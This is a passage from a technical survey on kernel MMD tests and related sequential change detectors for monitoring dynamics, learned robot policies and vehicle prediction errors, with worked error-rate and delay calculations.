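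Tests that share data are not independent, which changes the probability of at least one false alarm. Suppose the program compares the average of the latest 50 independent, normally distributed readings with an exactly known reference average. If each window drops one reading and adds one, the probability over 60 successive windows is only about 30%, but those windows cover only 109 readings. A program that tests after every reading for the full twelve and a half minutes runs all 60 of the separate tests and thousands more, and its first false alarm comes after about a minute on average. Sharing a short reference record also changes the probability. If all 60 separate windows are compared with the same 50 reference readings, it is about 66%, because the false alarms are concentrated in the runs where those readings happen to be unrepresentative.

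The simplest correction divides α by the number of tests, and it is valid however the tests depend on one another. Testing every 12.5 seconds gives 2,304 tests in an eight-hour day, so with α at 5%, each test must use a level of about 0.002%. A permutation test needs at least 46,080 labellings to reach that level. Gretton and colleagues' distribution-free threshold for 50 points rises from 0.69 to 1.13, while the MMD cannot exceed 1.41. The designer must also fix the number of tests in advance.

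*Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (Jiang and Bodenham, 2026) describes the error rate of a detector that never stops either as a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm or as an average run length, the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing changes. Separate tests at 5% have an average run length of 20 tests, or just over four minutes here. The counterpart of power is the expected detection delay, the average time from a change to the alarm, given that no false alarm came first.

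### Sliding windows and their delay

A sliding-window detector repeats the ordinary MMD test on the most recent data:

1. Thin the reference record and compute the average similarity within it once.
2. Collect deployment data until the window holds m retained points.
3. Compute the squared MMD between the window and the reference record, and compare it with the threshold.
4. When the next retained point arrives, drop the oldest one and repeat the test. Only the similarities that involve these two points change, so the update is cheap.

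If data is recorded at 200 Hz and thinned to every 50th sample, four points arrive per second, so a window of 50 points takes 12.5 seconds to fill. After a change, the old data takes just as long to leave the window. Until then, the squared MMD is s² times its full value, where s is the share of new data in the window.

The table shows the resulting delays for normally distributed speeds with a standard deviation of 1 rad/s, a kernel of width 1 and a very long reference record. Each threshold is a large-sample approximation to the value that one window in 2,304 exceeds by chance. The delay is the time until the average estimate reaches the threshold.

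| Retained points in window | Time to fill | Threshold for squared MMD | Delay, mean shifts by 1 rad/s | Delay, mean shifts by 0.5 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.25 s | 0.109 | 4.9 s | not reached |
| 50 | 12.5 s | 0.055 | 6.9 s | not reached |
| 100 | 25 s | 0.027 | 9.8 s | 19 s |
| 200 | 50 s | 0.014 | 14 s | 27 s |

A short window detects a large change sooner, but the average estimate for a small change never reaches the short window's threshold. A longer reference record lowers the threshold without adding delay. The delays in the table assume a test after every retained point. With a 50-point window, testing this often causes about one false alarm an hour, whereas testing separate windows at the same threshold would cause one every eight hours.

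Most of the delay comes from thinning. Massiani and colleagues' monitor for switching linear systems used a window of 50 unthinned transitions, which would take a quarter of a second to collect at 200 Hz.

### Scan statistics and cumulative sums

Change-point methods use a statistic that accounts for repeated testing and set the threshold for the whole run. *Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (2015) keeps the sliding window but divides the reference data into N blocks, each the size of the window. The statistic is the average of the N squared MMDs between the window and the blocks, divided by the standard deviation of that average when nothing has changed. Averaging reduces the noise from any one block, and the computation grows only linearly with N. In numerical experiments, *Reproduction of scan B-statistic for kernel change-point detection algorithm* (2024) found that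 the method still detected changes fairly quickly in hard cases where parametric statistics could fail.

The designer still has to choose the window length. Jiang and Bodenham describe a newer method by Wei and Xie that computes such a statistic for windows of many lengths at once and uses the largest value.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test has no window. The classical version, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up the logarithm of f₁(x)/f₀(x) over the observations x, where f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities before and after the change. The sum tends to fall before the change and rise afterwards, and the program resets it to zero whenever it would become negative. This test minimizes the worst-case detection delay for a given false-alarm rate, but it requires f₁, which the designer rarely knows.

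Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, replace the logarithm with a small MMD estimate. The program takes two new observations x, x′ and two reference points y, y′, and computes

v = k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y) − δ.

It then updates the sum to Z = max(0, Z + v) and raises an alarm when Z exceeds h. Before a change, v has mean −δ. Afterwards its mean is MMD² − δ, so the sum rises if the squared MMD is greater than δ. For a kernel with values between 0 and K, Flynn and Yoo prove that

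average run length ≥ 2 · exp( (h/4K) · ln(1 + δ/4K) ),

worst-case average delay ≤ 2h/(MMD² − δ) + 8K²/(MMD² − δ)².

In the paper's illustration, the variance of normally distributed data with mean 1 changed from 1 to 4 at sample 200. The kernel CUSUM, with h = 5 and δ = 1/40, raised an alarm at sample 225, and the classical CUSUM, with both densities known and h = 10, at sample 212. These delays are not directly comparable because the two thresholds allow very different numbers of false alarms. The classical version guarantees an average run length of e¹⁰, about 22,000 samples. For the kernel version, the bound above guarantees two samples, and a random-walk approximation gives a true value near 300. By the same approximation, the kernel version would need a threshold of about 23 to match 22,000, and its average delay would then be around 600 samples, or two and a half minutes at four retained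 samples per second.

Flynn and Yoo also measured run lengths and delays over 5,000 simulated sequences for each of four changes in four-dimensional data. For every change, the delay grew roughly with the logarithm of the average run length, so making false alarms much rarer added little delay. The delays differed widely between changes. The hardest change to detect replaced a normal distribution with a uniform one of the same mean and variance.

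All these guarantees assume independent observations, so a detector on raw states has to thin them first. Two methods allow for dependence in time. *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) covers systems whose next state depends on the past only through the present state, including those that a sensor observes indirectly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average run length and show that the worst-case delay grows at most like its logarithm. They tested the method on faults in direct-current microgrids and solar-power systems. In their setting, a change in the sensor also counts as a change.

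*Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel* (2022) gives similar bounds without requiring knowledge of the system before or after the change, but it assumes uniform ergodicity, which means that the effect of the starting state fades at a rate that holds for every starting state. The linear system x(k+1) = 0.98x(k) + w(k) violates this assumption because the effect can last arbitrarily long if the starting state is far enough from zero. A machine whose states stay within fixed limits may satisfy it.

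### Tests by betting

A test by betting controls the probability of ever raising a false alarm, with no limit on the number of looks at the data. Shekhar and Ramdas developed the kernel version in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021). The program starts with a wealth of 1. Before it sees the next pair, a deployment point x and a reference point y, it chooses a function f and a stake λ between 0 and 1. It then updates its wealth to

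W_new = W · [1 + λ(f(x) − f(y))],

where f has a range of at most one, so that the wealth cannot become negative. If both points come from the same distribution and are independent of the past, f(x) − f(y) has mean zero, and no betting rule makes the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. A program that raises an alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has a false alarm probability of at most 5% over its whole life.

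If the distributions differ, betting with a well-chosen f increases the bettor's wealth. Shekhar and Ramdas use the MMD's witness function, estimated from the pairs already seen. The kernel must be bounded, because an unbounded one allows losses greater than the stake. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023) instead bet with a classifier that learns to predict which sample a point came from. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) includes both methods in work that follows Shafer's principle of testing by betting.

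Suppose f(x) − f(y) averages 0.2 after a change, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best stake is about 0.7, and the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.07 per pair. Starting from 1, the wealth reaches 20 after about 43 pairs, or 11 seconds at four retained samples per second. The program needs more data, beyond these pairs, to learn f.

This delay assumes that the test starts at the moment of the change. During a long quiet period, a program that keeps betting usually loses most of its wealth and has to earn it back after the change. One remedy is to open a new account with one unit at every step and raise an alarm when all accounts together hold c units. If nothing changes, the expected total grows by one unit per step, so the average run length, which is the mean number of steps before a false alarm, is at least c. For an average run length of at least eight hours at four points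 per second, c is 115,200, and an account opened at the change reaches c units in about 42 seconds.

The reference data can run out because each bet uses a fresh point. Eight hours of monitoring uses 115,200 points, which take another eight hours to record. If the program reuses old points, it can learn the peculiarities of that record and win bets by exploiting them, even when nothing has changed. Flynn and Yoo's cumulative sum is less sensitive to reuse because it subtracts δ. For the normal speeds in the table, a record of 400 points has an average squared MMD of about 0.001 from the distribution that produced it, far below their δ of 0.025.

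Dependence in time also lets the program's wealth grow when nothing has changed. If the program keeps every 50th sample of the system with coefficient 0.98, neighbouring samples still have a correlation of 0.36. A rule that bets on each point having the same sign as the last then reaches a wealth of 20 after about 220 points, in less than a minute. It is better to bet on prediction errors, because an accurate model leaves them independent and the program can use all 200 per second. Keeping the average run length at eight hours then raises c to 5,760,000, but the 42-second detection delay in the example would still fall to about 1.1 seconds if the change moved the errors as clearly as it moved the states.

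### Confidence bounds valid at all times

The regression bound behind Massiani and colleagues' conditional test holds at every record length, even for dependent transitions. A program can therefore repeat the test after each new transition with the same threshold formula. The error probability then bounds the chance of making even one wrong rejection across all states and times.

This protection widens the bound only a little. In the earlier comparison of slopes, with one linear coefficient, states of variance 1 and λ = 1, the noise part of the bound contains the factor √(2 ln(√(1 + n)/δ)). For δ = 2.5%, this factor rises from 3.7 at 400 transitions to 4.6 at 720,000, the number collected in an hour at 200 Hz.

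However, the guarantee covers a record that grows from a fixed start, and a sliding window starts a new record at every step. In a growing record, old data dilute the change. If the change happens after an hour, the next ten seconds supply less than 0.3% of the transitions. A compromise is to start a new record every minute and allow the j-th record an error probability of 6δ/(π²j²), because these shares add up to at most δ however many records follow. After a day, the noise factor for a one-minute record is about two thirds larger than for a single record. Neither the guarantee nor this correction applies to the bootstrapped thresholds.

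### Event-triggered learning

An alarm from any of these detectors can trigger learning a new dynamics model. *Event-triggered Learning* (Solowjow and Trimpe, 2019) develops this idea for a sender and a receiver that share a network. Both use the same model to predict the sender's state. The sender transmits its true state only when the prediction is wrong by more than a set amount, and both predictions then restart from the true state. If the model is right and the system is linear, the error starts again from zero after every transmission. The times between transmissions are then independent and identically distributed, although the states are not, so a test on these times needs no thinning.

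The trigger compares the average of the last n times with the average of m times simulated from the model. If no interval can exceed τ_max, the program relearns the model when the averages differ by at least

τ_max · √( (n + m)/(2nm) · ln(2/α) ).

In a simulated example, the true coefficient was 0.9, but the model used 0.8 and predicted an average interval of 28.6 steps. The program waited until it had 300 intervals, which took 4,961 steps, an average of 16.5 per interval. The difference of 12.1 steps exceeded the threshold of 7.9, so the program updated the model. With more intervals, the test can detect smaller errors, but collecting them takes longer.

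Two errors in a model can cancel out when only averages are compared. With a coefficient of 0.5 and noise that was too strong, the model predicted almost exactly the real system's average interval. A second trigger, which applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the whole distribution of intervals, still detected the mismatch.

Schlüter, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control*, monitor the control cost instead. The cost J is the sum of xᵀQx over the last 200 steps, where the matrix Q weights deviations and control effort. For any ξ > 0, the Chernoff bound gives

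P(J ≥ κ) ≤ E exp(ξJ) · exp(−ξκ).

For a linear system with normal noise, the 200 states are jointly normal, and their covariance, including correlations across time, can be computed from the model. E exp(ξJ) is then the product of the terms (1 − 2ξλ_j)^(−1/2), where the λ_j are the eigenvalues of that covariance after weighting by Q. The program chooses the ξ that gives the smallest upper threshold and computes a lower threshold in the same way. This method accounts for dependence between states without discarding data, but only if the linear model and its noise distribution are accurate.

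In a simulation with four changes, this trigger took between 50 and 280 steps to detect each one. A trigger based on averages of well-separated cost samples missed one change and took between 435 and 2,480 steps to detect the others. For a larger simulation with almost four billion steps and 397,636 changes, Schlüter and colleagues report a misfire rate below 0.01%, compared with their design limit of 1%. If that rate is per time step, as the limit is, there could still be one misfire every 20 seconds on average at 500 Hz, though misfires in overlapping windows come in clusters.

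They then tested the method on a rotary pendulum like Baumann and Schön's, sampled at 500 Hz. The trigger fired only after the cost had stayed outside its thresholds for more than 10 seconds, so that a knock would not start a learning experiment. The pendulum began with a slightly wrong model, and its cost soon exceeded the upper threshold. A chance dip below the threshold at 7.758 seconds restarted the count, so the trigger fired at 17.758 seconds. The program excited the pendulum with a chirp, fitted a new model, and computed a new controller and new thresholds. The average cost fell by about half. After about six minutes, the experimenters added a weight to the pole, and the trigger fired again at 374.272 seconds. This single run on one machine shows that the whole sequence can work, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

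The 10-second rule suppresses most random false alarms because it spans 25 separate windows of 0.4 seconds. It would do much less for an MMD window of 12.5 seconds, since windows 10 seconds apart still share a fifth of their data. It also cannot remove an alarm caused by a persistent flaw in the assumptions. Schlüter and colleagues, for example, had to exclude runs in which a twisted sensor wire pulled the pendulum away from its usual position. *Event-triggered Learning for Resource-efficient Networked Control* (2018), the first paper on the method, used a 120-second rule on a pole balanced by a cart, which leaves the machine with the wrong model for at least two minutes after a real change.

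### After an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause, which can't be determined from the test statistic alone. A cautious first step is to switch to a controller that is safe in every known context, if one exists. The switch changes which states the machine visits, so a test on states or transitions will keep raising alarms unless it has a separate reference record for the safe controller.

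The program can then check the sensors before it collects data for a new model. Baumann, Solowjow and colleagues, in *Event-triggered Pulse Control with Model Learning (if Necessary)*, show why this check must be separate from the regression. They fit a linear model with a constant term to account for a steady load, but a constant sensor error b also produces a constant term, (I − A)b, where A is the matrix that maps each state to the next. The program cannot tell the two apart from the recorded data, so if it only refits its model, it may mistake a slipped sensor for a new load.

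If the sensors are sound, the program looks for a matching stored context, and if it finds none, it starts to learn. Data from ordinary operation are often poor for learning. Solowjow (2023) explained in a seminar, also titled *Event-triggered Learning*, that a good controller keeps the machine near its set point, while learning needs data from a wide range of motion. Schlüter and colleagues therefore use a separate experiment, and they note that it was hard to design a chirp that excites the pendulum enough without driving its arm into the hardware limits. They switch the trigger off during the experiment because it would react to the chirp, which leaves the machine without a detector during that time.

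The window that caused the alarm should not become the new reference record. It was selected because its data looked unusual, so it may be unrepresentative, especially if the alarm was false. After a real change, it also still contains data from the old context. Fresh data recorded after the transient has faded avoid both problems and allow a second test at the original significance level. If the new record matches the old reference, the program can keep its model, though a test on a short record may miss a real change. Relearning after a false alarm may replace a model trained on hours of data with a worse one trained on a minute.

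### Renewing the reference data

A reference record also becomes outdated when there is no alarm. A warm gearbox has less friction than a cold one, so a detector that compares afternoon data with a record from the early morning may raise an alarm every day. A detector that instead compares the latest data with the data just before them can avoid this problem, but it cannot detect slow changes.

Suppose the pole's average speed drifts by 0.01 rad/s per minute. If each window of 200 retained points is compared with data from one minute earlier, the average speeds always differ by 0.01 rad/s. The squared MMD is then about 0.00002, well below the table's threshold of 0.014. With a fixed reference record, the difference grows, and the average estimate crosses that threshold after about 27 minutes.

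Forgetting old data gradually has the same weakness. Jiang and Bodenham's detector keeps a weighted average embedding of all past data. It reduces the weights of old points by a forgetting factor, which it adjusts to forget faster when new observations differ from past ones. They report shorter delays than several other kernel methods on independent data. The statistic is the squared length of the average embedding. With a Gaussian kernel, this length is the same for a distribution and a shifted copy of it, so a shift changes the statistic only while the average includes data from both. If a share s of the weight is on new data, the statistic falls by s(1 − s) times the squared MMD, which is at most a quarter of the squared MMD. Once the detector has forgotten the old data, the statistic returns to its former value. A drift that is slow relative to the rate of forgetting barely changes the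 statistic.

A safer design keeps two reference records. The first dates from when an engineer last checked the machine and its model, and the program never overwrites it. The program updates the second with recent data, but only after a waiting period longer than the usual detection delay, so that a change can trigger an alarm before its data enter the record. An alarm from the test against the recent record suggests an abrupt change, while an alarm only from the test against the fixed record suggests drift. In the case of drift, an engineer can decide whether to relearn the model, repair the machine or accept the new condition as normal. The two tests have to share the permitted false alarm rate.

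The fixed record should include known variation from the start. If the gearbox warms up every day, the engineer can store separate records for cold and warm operation and choose between them with a temperature sensor. A single pooled record would need no sensor, but a window from a warm gearbox would differ from it even on a normal day.

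## Evidence from learned robot policies and comparison with other monitors

Many current robots are controlled by a learned policy, a network trained on demonstrations of a task to turn camera images and joint positions directly into actions. These robots have no dynamics model whose errors a program could test, so researchers have applied the MMD to the policy's output instead.

A diffusion policy, a common type of learned robot policy, starts from random noise and refines it in many small steps into a sequence of future actions. Different noise gives a different sequence, so the policy represents a probability distribution over sequences. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, some sequences steer it left and others steer it right.

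### Comparing successive plans

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, introduced a monitor called STAC, for statistical temporal action consistency. It relies on an overlap between plans. The policy proposes the next h actions, the robot executes only the first k, and the policy then proposes h new ones. Two successive proposals therefore cover h − k steps in common. STAC compares them as follows:

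1. At time t, draw B action sequences from the policy and keep the part from step t + k onwards.
2. At time t + k, draw B new sequences and keep the part that covers the same steps.
3. Compute the squared MMD between the two sets, treating each partial sequence as one data point.
4. Add the result to a running total, and raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

Dependence in time is not a problem in step 3, because the program draws the sequences itself, with fresh noise for each. An ordinary two-sample threshold would still be useless. The policy receives new images between the two proposals, so their distributions almost always differ a little, even when the task is going well.

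Agia and colleagues instead run the policy under normal conditions and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the successful runs' final totals. The squared MMD (with self-comparisons) is never negative, so the total never falls, and a run that ends below the threshold was below it throughout. Calibrating on each run's final total therefore accounts for repeated testing during the run. A new successful run from the same distribution causes a false alarm at most 5% of the time, by the same ranking argument used for a library of 20 whole records. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction.

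The bound on false alarms depends on the number of calibration runs. With 50 runs, a threshold at the second-highest total limits the false alarm rate to 2/51, or 3.9%. With ten, even a threshold at the highest total only limits it to 1/11, or 9.1%, so the ten runs that Agia and colleagues used on a real robot cannot support a 5% guarantee. They also removed successful but jittery runs from the simulated calibration data by hand, so the bound doesn't cover such runs. Calibrating on the policy's training demonstrations instead of its own runs caused many more false alarms, probably because the policy visits different states from those in the demonstrations.

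In the main simulated test, two mobile robots had to close a box with three lids. Using box sizes outside the range in the demonstrations lowered the policy's success rate from 91% to 41%. The table compares monitors that all add up a score over the run and use thresholds set from the same 50 successful runs.

| Score | Failures detected | False alarms | False alarms, unusual boxes only |
|---|---|---|---|
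| MMD between successive plans (STAC) | 99% | 6% | 7% |
| Error in reconstructing the new plan from the previous state | 92% | 3% | 0% |
| Diffusion training loss on the proposed actions | 100% | 9% | 6% |
| Distance from the old plan to the closest new one | 100% | 23% | 73% |
| Distance in the features of a pretrained image network (CLIP) | 100% | 32% | 100% |
| Distance in the policy's own features | 94% | 30% | 100% |
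| Variance of the proposed actions | 26% | 4% | 0% |

The first three rows correspond to accuracies of 96%, 95% and 94%, which are too close to justify preferring the MMD. STAC had a clearer advantage in PushT, a task where the robot can push a T-shaped object into place in several ways. It was the only method with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success on failed and successful runs) above 90%. Replacing the MMD with another statistical distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, gave similar results in both tasks. The evidence therefore supports comparing distributions of plans more than using the MMD in particular.

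Part of the detection rate may reflect the length of the runs. A failed run continues until the time limit, while a successful one can end early, so even a constant score per step would add up to a higher total in failed runs. Every row of the table has this advantage, but the last row reaches only 26%, so run length alone is probably not enough to produce a high detection rate.

STAC also detected fewer failures when the interval between proposals was shorter. In PushT, it detected 95% of failures with k = 8 steps between proposals, 78% with k = 4 and 61% with k = 2, because less happens in a shorter interval that could change the plan.

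In a hardware experiment, a mobile robot had to push a chair under a table. The Kullback-Leibler version of STAC detected eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. A monitor based on the variance of the proposed actions detected six failures, also with one false alarm. The 95% confidence interval for a detection rate of eight in ten is 44% to 97%, so the experiment is too small to show which monitor is better.

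STAC misses failures in which the robot does the wrong thing consistently, such as dropping a cloth short of the object it should cover. In tests where most failures were of this kind, it detected only 44% of them. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images and video, to judge whether the robot is making progress. The combination, called Sentinel, detected 93% of the failures in these tests. But for the erratic failures in the table, adding the model raised detection by one percentage point and the false alarm rate from 6% to 13%.

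### Erratic output and changed dynamics

A change in dynamics can make successive plans inconsistent. Suppose x(k+1) = x(k) + b u(k), and a policy is trained with b = 1 to halve x at every step. From state x, it plans the actions −x/2 and then −x/4. If b is still 1, the robot reaches x/2 after the first action, and the new plan starts with −x/4, as before. If a heavier load halves b, the robot reaches only 3x/4, and the new plan starts with −3x/8 instead of −x/4.

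But the same kind of disagreement can occur when a person nudges the robot, or when a policy alternates between two routes even though nothing outside it has changed. A policy that always proposes zero is perfectly consistent under any load. STAC can therefore raise an alarm when there is no new context, or miss one when there is. The pendulum experiments are more relevant to choosing between stored dynamics models, although they involved only three conditions.

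### A trigger for expensive checks

*EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same cumulative MMD to decide when a robot needs help. It leaves the trained policy unchanged. When the MMD exceeds a threshold, EVE uses vision-language models to examine the scene and suggest a correction, then steers the next action sequence towards it.

Consulting the models takes 11.6 seconds with the largest network Ali and colleagues used, which is too slow to do at every step. RoboMonkey, a competing system with a specially trained verifier, takes only one second per check but checks every step. Its simulated runs averaged 378 seconds, compared with 333 for EVE.

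The gains in task performance were modest. On seven simulated tabletop tasks, with 48 runs for each of three random seeds, the average success rate rose from 67.1% to 72.2%. On six mobile manipulation tasks with about 1,000 runs each, the change ranged from −0.4 to +2.2 percentage points. On five two-armed tasks with 288 runs each, it ranged from −0.7 to +3.8 points. Two independent sets of 1,000 runs often differ by two points by chance, though matched starting conditions reduce this variation.

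These figures measure the policy, the trigger and the advice together. The direct evidence for the trigger comes from plots in which the MMD separates failed from successful runs on the six mobile tasks, and from individual cases. In one case, the MMD jumped while the robot repeatedly failed to open a drawer fully, and the correction that followed led to success. On the real robot arm, Ali and colleagues called for advice during the first two action sequences of a run, so those trials provide little evidence about the trigger.

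They also tuned the threshold for performance, searching values from 0.8 to 1.2 together with other settings for the two-armed tasks. This tuning does not bound the false alarm rate. That is tolerable here because a false alarm wastes a few seconds and perhaps leads to a poor suggestion, but the same threshold would be hard to justify if every alarm stopped a production line.

STAC is still a common baseline for newer robot policies. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two other scores and compares the combination with STAC and two further baselines on six real tasks. It reports that the combination performs about as well as the baselines and often better, with little extra computation. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a faster variant of STAC as a baseline, which draws one sequence at a time instead of a batch. Results against that variant are weak evidence about the MMD, which needs a batch. In the box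 task, a measure that also used the distance between single sequences instead of comparing distributions raised false alarms in 73% of the successful runs with unusual boxes.

### Two-sample tests on road data

Vehicle data allow a closer comparison with the detectors in earlier sections, because a self-driving car must predict how other vehicles will move. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) monitor the error of such predictions on three real driving datasets.

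Guo and Su found that these errors switch between a low and a high level even in normal traffic. The estimated probability of a switch at each step is 0.15 in steady highway driving and 0.91 in areas full of pedestrians. A monitor that reacts to the high level alone would raise an alarm at every busy junction. They therefore form pairs of successive errors, (e(t−1), e(t)), whose distribution also reflects how often the level switches. They divide the stream into blocks, compute the MMD between each block and the training data, subtract an offset ζ, and add up the results as in a CUSUM test.

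The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scores would give a probability of 0.5.

| Monitor | Highway | Mixed urban | Unstructured urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score for single moments | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Best CUSUM without MMD | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| CUSUM with MMD | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Accumulating evidence over time accounts for more of the improvement than the MMD does. Moving from single moments to the best ordinary CUSUM adds 0.13 to 0.15, and the MMD adds another 0.05 to 0.07. The error is still large for a safety system. With a threshold that catches 95% of abnormal cases, the MMD version flags 24% of normal cases on highways and 39% in unstructured urban traffic, compared with 36% and 51% for the best ordinary CUSUM.

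The method's stated condition requires the offset ζ to lie between zero and the MMD after the change, which is too weak for short blocks. For ten independent pairs of standard normal values and a kernel of width 1, the MMD averages about 0.25 when nothing has changed. With any smaller offset, the sum rises steadily and eventually causes a false alarm. The offset must exceed this baseline, so the detector needs longer blocks to reliably find changes whose MMD is below the baseline.

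Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, use two-sample tests to compare the traffic that two versions of driving software encountered. If the traffic differed, engineers cannot tell whether the version with fewer incidents is better or had an easier route. The method compresses each recorded traffic scene into a short vector, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets of scenes apart. If the classifier's accuracy on new scenes is a, the probability of some event differs between the two distributions by at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error.

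On synthetic data, the classifier's accuracy was 49.9% when there was no difference, 53.1% with a local difference and 64.9% with a large one. The MMD, Wasserstein and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests led to the same three decisions. The MMD test gave a p-value of 0.016 for both the local and the large difference, probably because the number of permutations allowed no smaller value. Such a p-value indicates a difference but not its size, whereas the classifier's accuracy indicates both. The classifier's output also shows which scenes differ.

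Lu and colleagues then reweight the scenes from one set to match the traffic in the other. They hold the driving software fixed in their analysis, but the vector describes the car's own motion as well as the traffic. Comparing sets from different software versions would therefore raise the same problem as a new controller on the same machine. The classifier may detect the new driving style, and the reweighting may remove part of the difference that engineers want to measure.

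### What the rival monitors need

A simpler alternative to an MMD test on prediction errors is a fixed limit on each error. It needs a model and a record of the model's normal errors, and it is hard to beat for large changes. If the errors are independent, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and arrive 200 times per second, a limit of about 5.2 gives one false alarm in eight hours on average. A change that shifts the average error by 6 usually crosses this limit at the first step. If the shift is only 0.2, the first alarm comes after about five hours on average. An MMD test on non-overlapping windows of 2,000 errors, with a long reference record and a similar false alarm rate, almost always detects that smaller shift within 20 seconds. It makes sense to run both monitors if they split the permitted false alarm rate.

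**Disagreement within an ensemble.** An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same data from different random initial parameters. Their predictions tend to diverge where training data were scarce. Measuring this disagreement requires no window of deployment data and can give a warning before the robot acts. But it can miss a new context, because if the models receive only the state and the input, their disagreement at a given state and input is the same whatever weight hangs on the pole. It rises only if the weight drives the pole into unfamiliar states. A model's prediction error, by contrast, changes as soon as the pole's response does.

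Agia and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison because each would require training several diffusion policies and running all of them during operation. They instead tested the variance of a single policy's actions, which doesn't measure disagreement between models, so its poor result isn't evidence against ensembles. Guo and Su write that ensembles slow down predictions for many vehicles and can remain overconfident under severe shifts.

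**Feature-space distance monitors** use a network to turn each observation into a vector, then measure how far this vector lies from those in the reference data. They need neither failed runs nor a dynamics model, and they can work from a single observation. In the box task, a monitor using the policy's own features raised an alarm after an average of 1.6 seconds in failed runs with unusual boxes, compared with 14.7 seconds for STAC. However, it also raised an alarm in every successful run with an unusual box, because the features reflect the size of the box rather than whether the policy can handle it. The same approach performed well in PushT because unfamiliar states there usually meant failure. Conversely, the monitor can initially miss a weight that the camera cannot see, because the observation looks normal until the motion changes.

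Conformal prediction can set a threshold for any score, including an MMD, so it is an alternative to permutation and the distribution-free bounds, not to the MMD itself. It needs a set of complete runs that are exchangeable with future normal ones. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes two earlier conformal detectors. FIPER combines the novelty of observations with the spread of the proposed actions, and FAIL-Detect varies its threshold during a run.

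A time-varying threshold can speed up detection. Suppose the highest total in a successful run grows evenly to 1 over 20 seconds. If a failing policy's total grows twice as fast from the start, it reaches a constant threshold of 1 after 10 seconds. It would cross a threshold that rises with the normal total almost at once, though such a threshold needs some margin for random variation early in the run. *FailureSpot* also uses a time-varying threshold, while *VLA-FAIL* uses a constant one.

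A conformal threshold calibrated on successful runs limits false alarms but does not guarantee that failures will be detected. Agia and colleagues point out that a detection guarantee would also require failed runs. Some monitors learn from failures. *VLA-Scope* describes SAFE as training detectors on a policy's internal features and the outcomes of its runs. Such a detector can ignore harmless novelty, as long as future failures resemble the ones in its training data.

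### Harmless and harmful shifts

The false alarms with unusual boxes illustrate a general objection to tests for distribution shift, which is that a shift doesn't always make the robot fail. The boxes had changed, so an alarm about the change was correct, but the robot still closed the box in 41% of those runs. An operator who sees many such alarms will soon ignore them.

A harmful shift can also be too small to detect. Suppose a robot is allowed to fail in at most one run out of 1,000, and a new condition that always causes failure now occurs in 2% of runs. If nothing else has changed, the other 98% of runs follow the old distribution. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD between the new mixture and the old data is then at most 0.02² × 2 = 0.0008. For 400 runs per sample, each summarised by one number with roughly normal spread, the test's threshold is about 0.004, so it will usually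 miss the change.

Testing the outcomes works much better in this case. If the program raises an alarm after three or more failures in 400 runs, its false alarm rate at the tolerated failure rate is below 1%, and it detects the rise to 2% about 99% of the time. Shifts that leave the failure rate unchanged don't affect the test. However, it requires a clear way to recognise each failure, and about eight failures will occur in 400 runs at the 2% rate. That is acceptable for a robot that drops parts into the wrong bin, but it may not be for one that works next to people.

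When the outcomes are not available, the risk has to be inferred from other data. Zheng and colleagues use encoded operating conditions to test whether the share of conditions that lead to a violation is still tolerable. They assume invariance, meaning that a shift may change how often safe and unsafe conditions occur, but not how the encoded points are distributed within each group.

Under this assumption, the problem with mixtures becomes an advantage. If the share of violations changes from π₀ to π, the MMD between the old and new encoded points is |π − π₀| times the MMD between the safe and unsafe groups. The distance then depends only on the share of violations, so a shift within the safe group has no effect. An encoder that separates the two groups well makes even a small increase in violations detectable. The threshold must still allow for every tolerable share, because a decrease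 in violations also raises the MMD.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate equals the chosen level if the threshold comes from perfect knowledge of the safe conditions, and approaches that level in large samples if the threshold comes from data. They also violated the invariance assumption by controlled amounts, and the test's decisions remained correct as long as the violation was smaller than the safety margin. In practice, nobody can measure that violation for a danger missing from the training data. The encoder may place a new type of unsafe condition among the safe ones, leaving no evidence for the test to reject.

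A shift detector can also give an early signal while another method makes the decision. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) monitors the MMD between learned features of recent and reference data, in a scheme that uses online risk certificates and limits the number of interventions. Similarly, Lu and colleagues estimate how much a shift distorts a performance figure before they correct it. They show that even a correct adjustment can make the figure less accurate, because reweighting raises the variance. Suppose hard braking occurs in 10% of the recorded scenes but would occur in 12% of the target traffic. If reweighting doubles the per-scene variance from 0.09 to 0.18, the correction reduces the mean squared error only with more than 0.09/0.02² = 225 scenes. With fewer scenes, the uncorrected figure is more accurate, although at any sample size a large enough bias would make the corrected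 figure better.

### Deliberate manipulation of sensor data

All these monitors assume that the readings come from the machine. Unlike random faults, an attacker's false readings can be designed to avoid an alarm. Passing a two-sample test then shows only that the received data resemble the reference data as far as the test can detect with its kernel scale and sample size. If the false readings follow the reference distribution exactly, the null hypothesis is true for the data the test receives, so more samples cannot help detect the attack.

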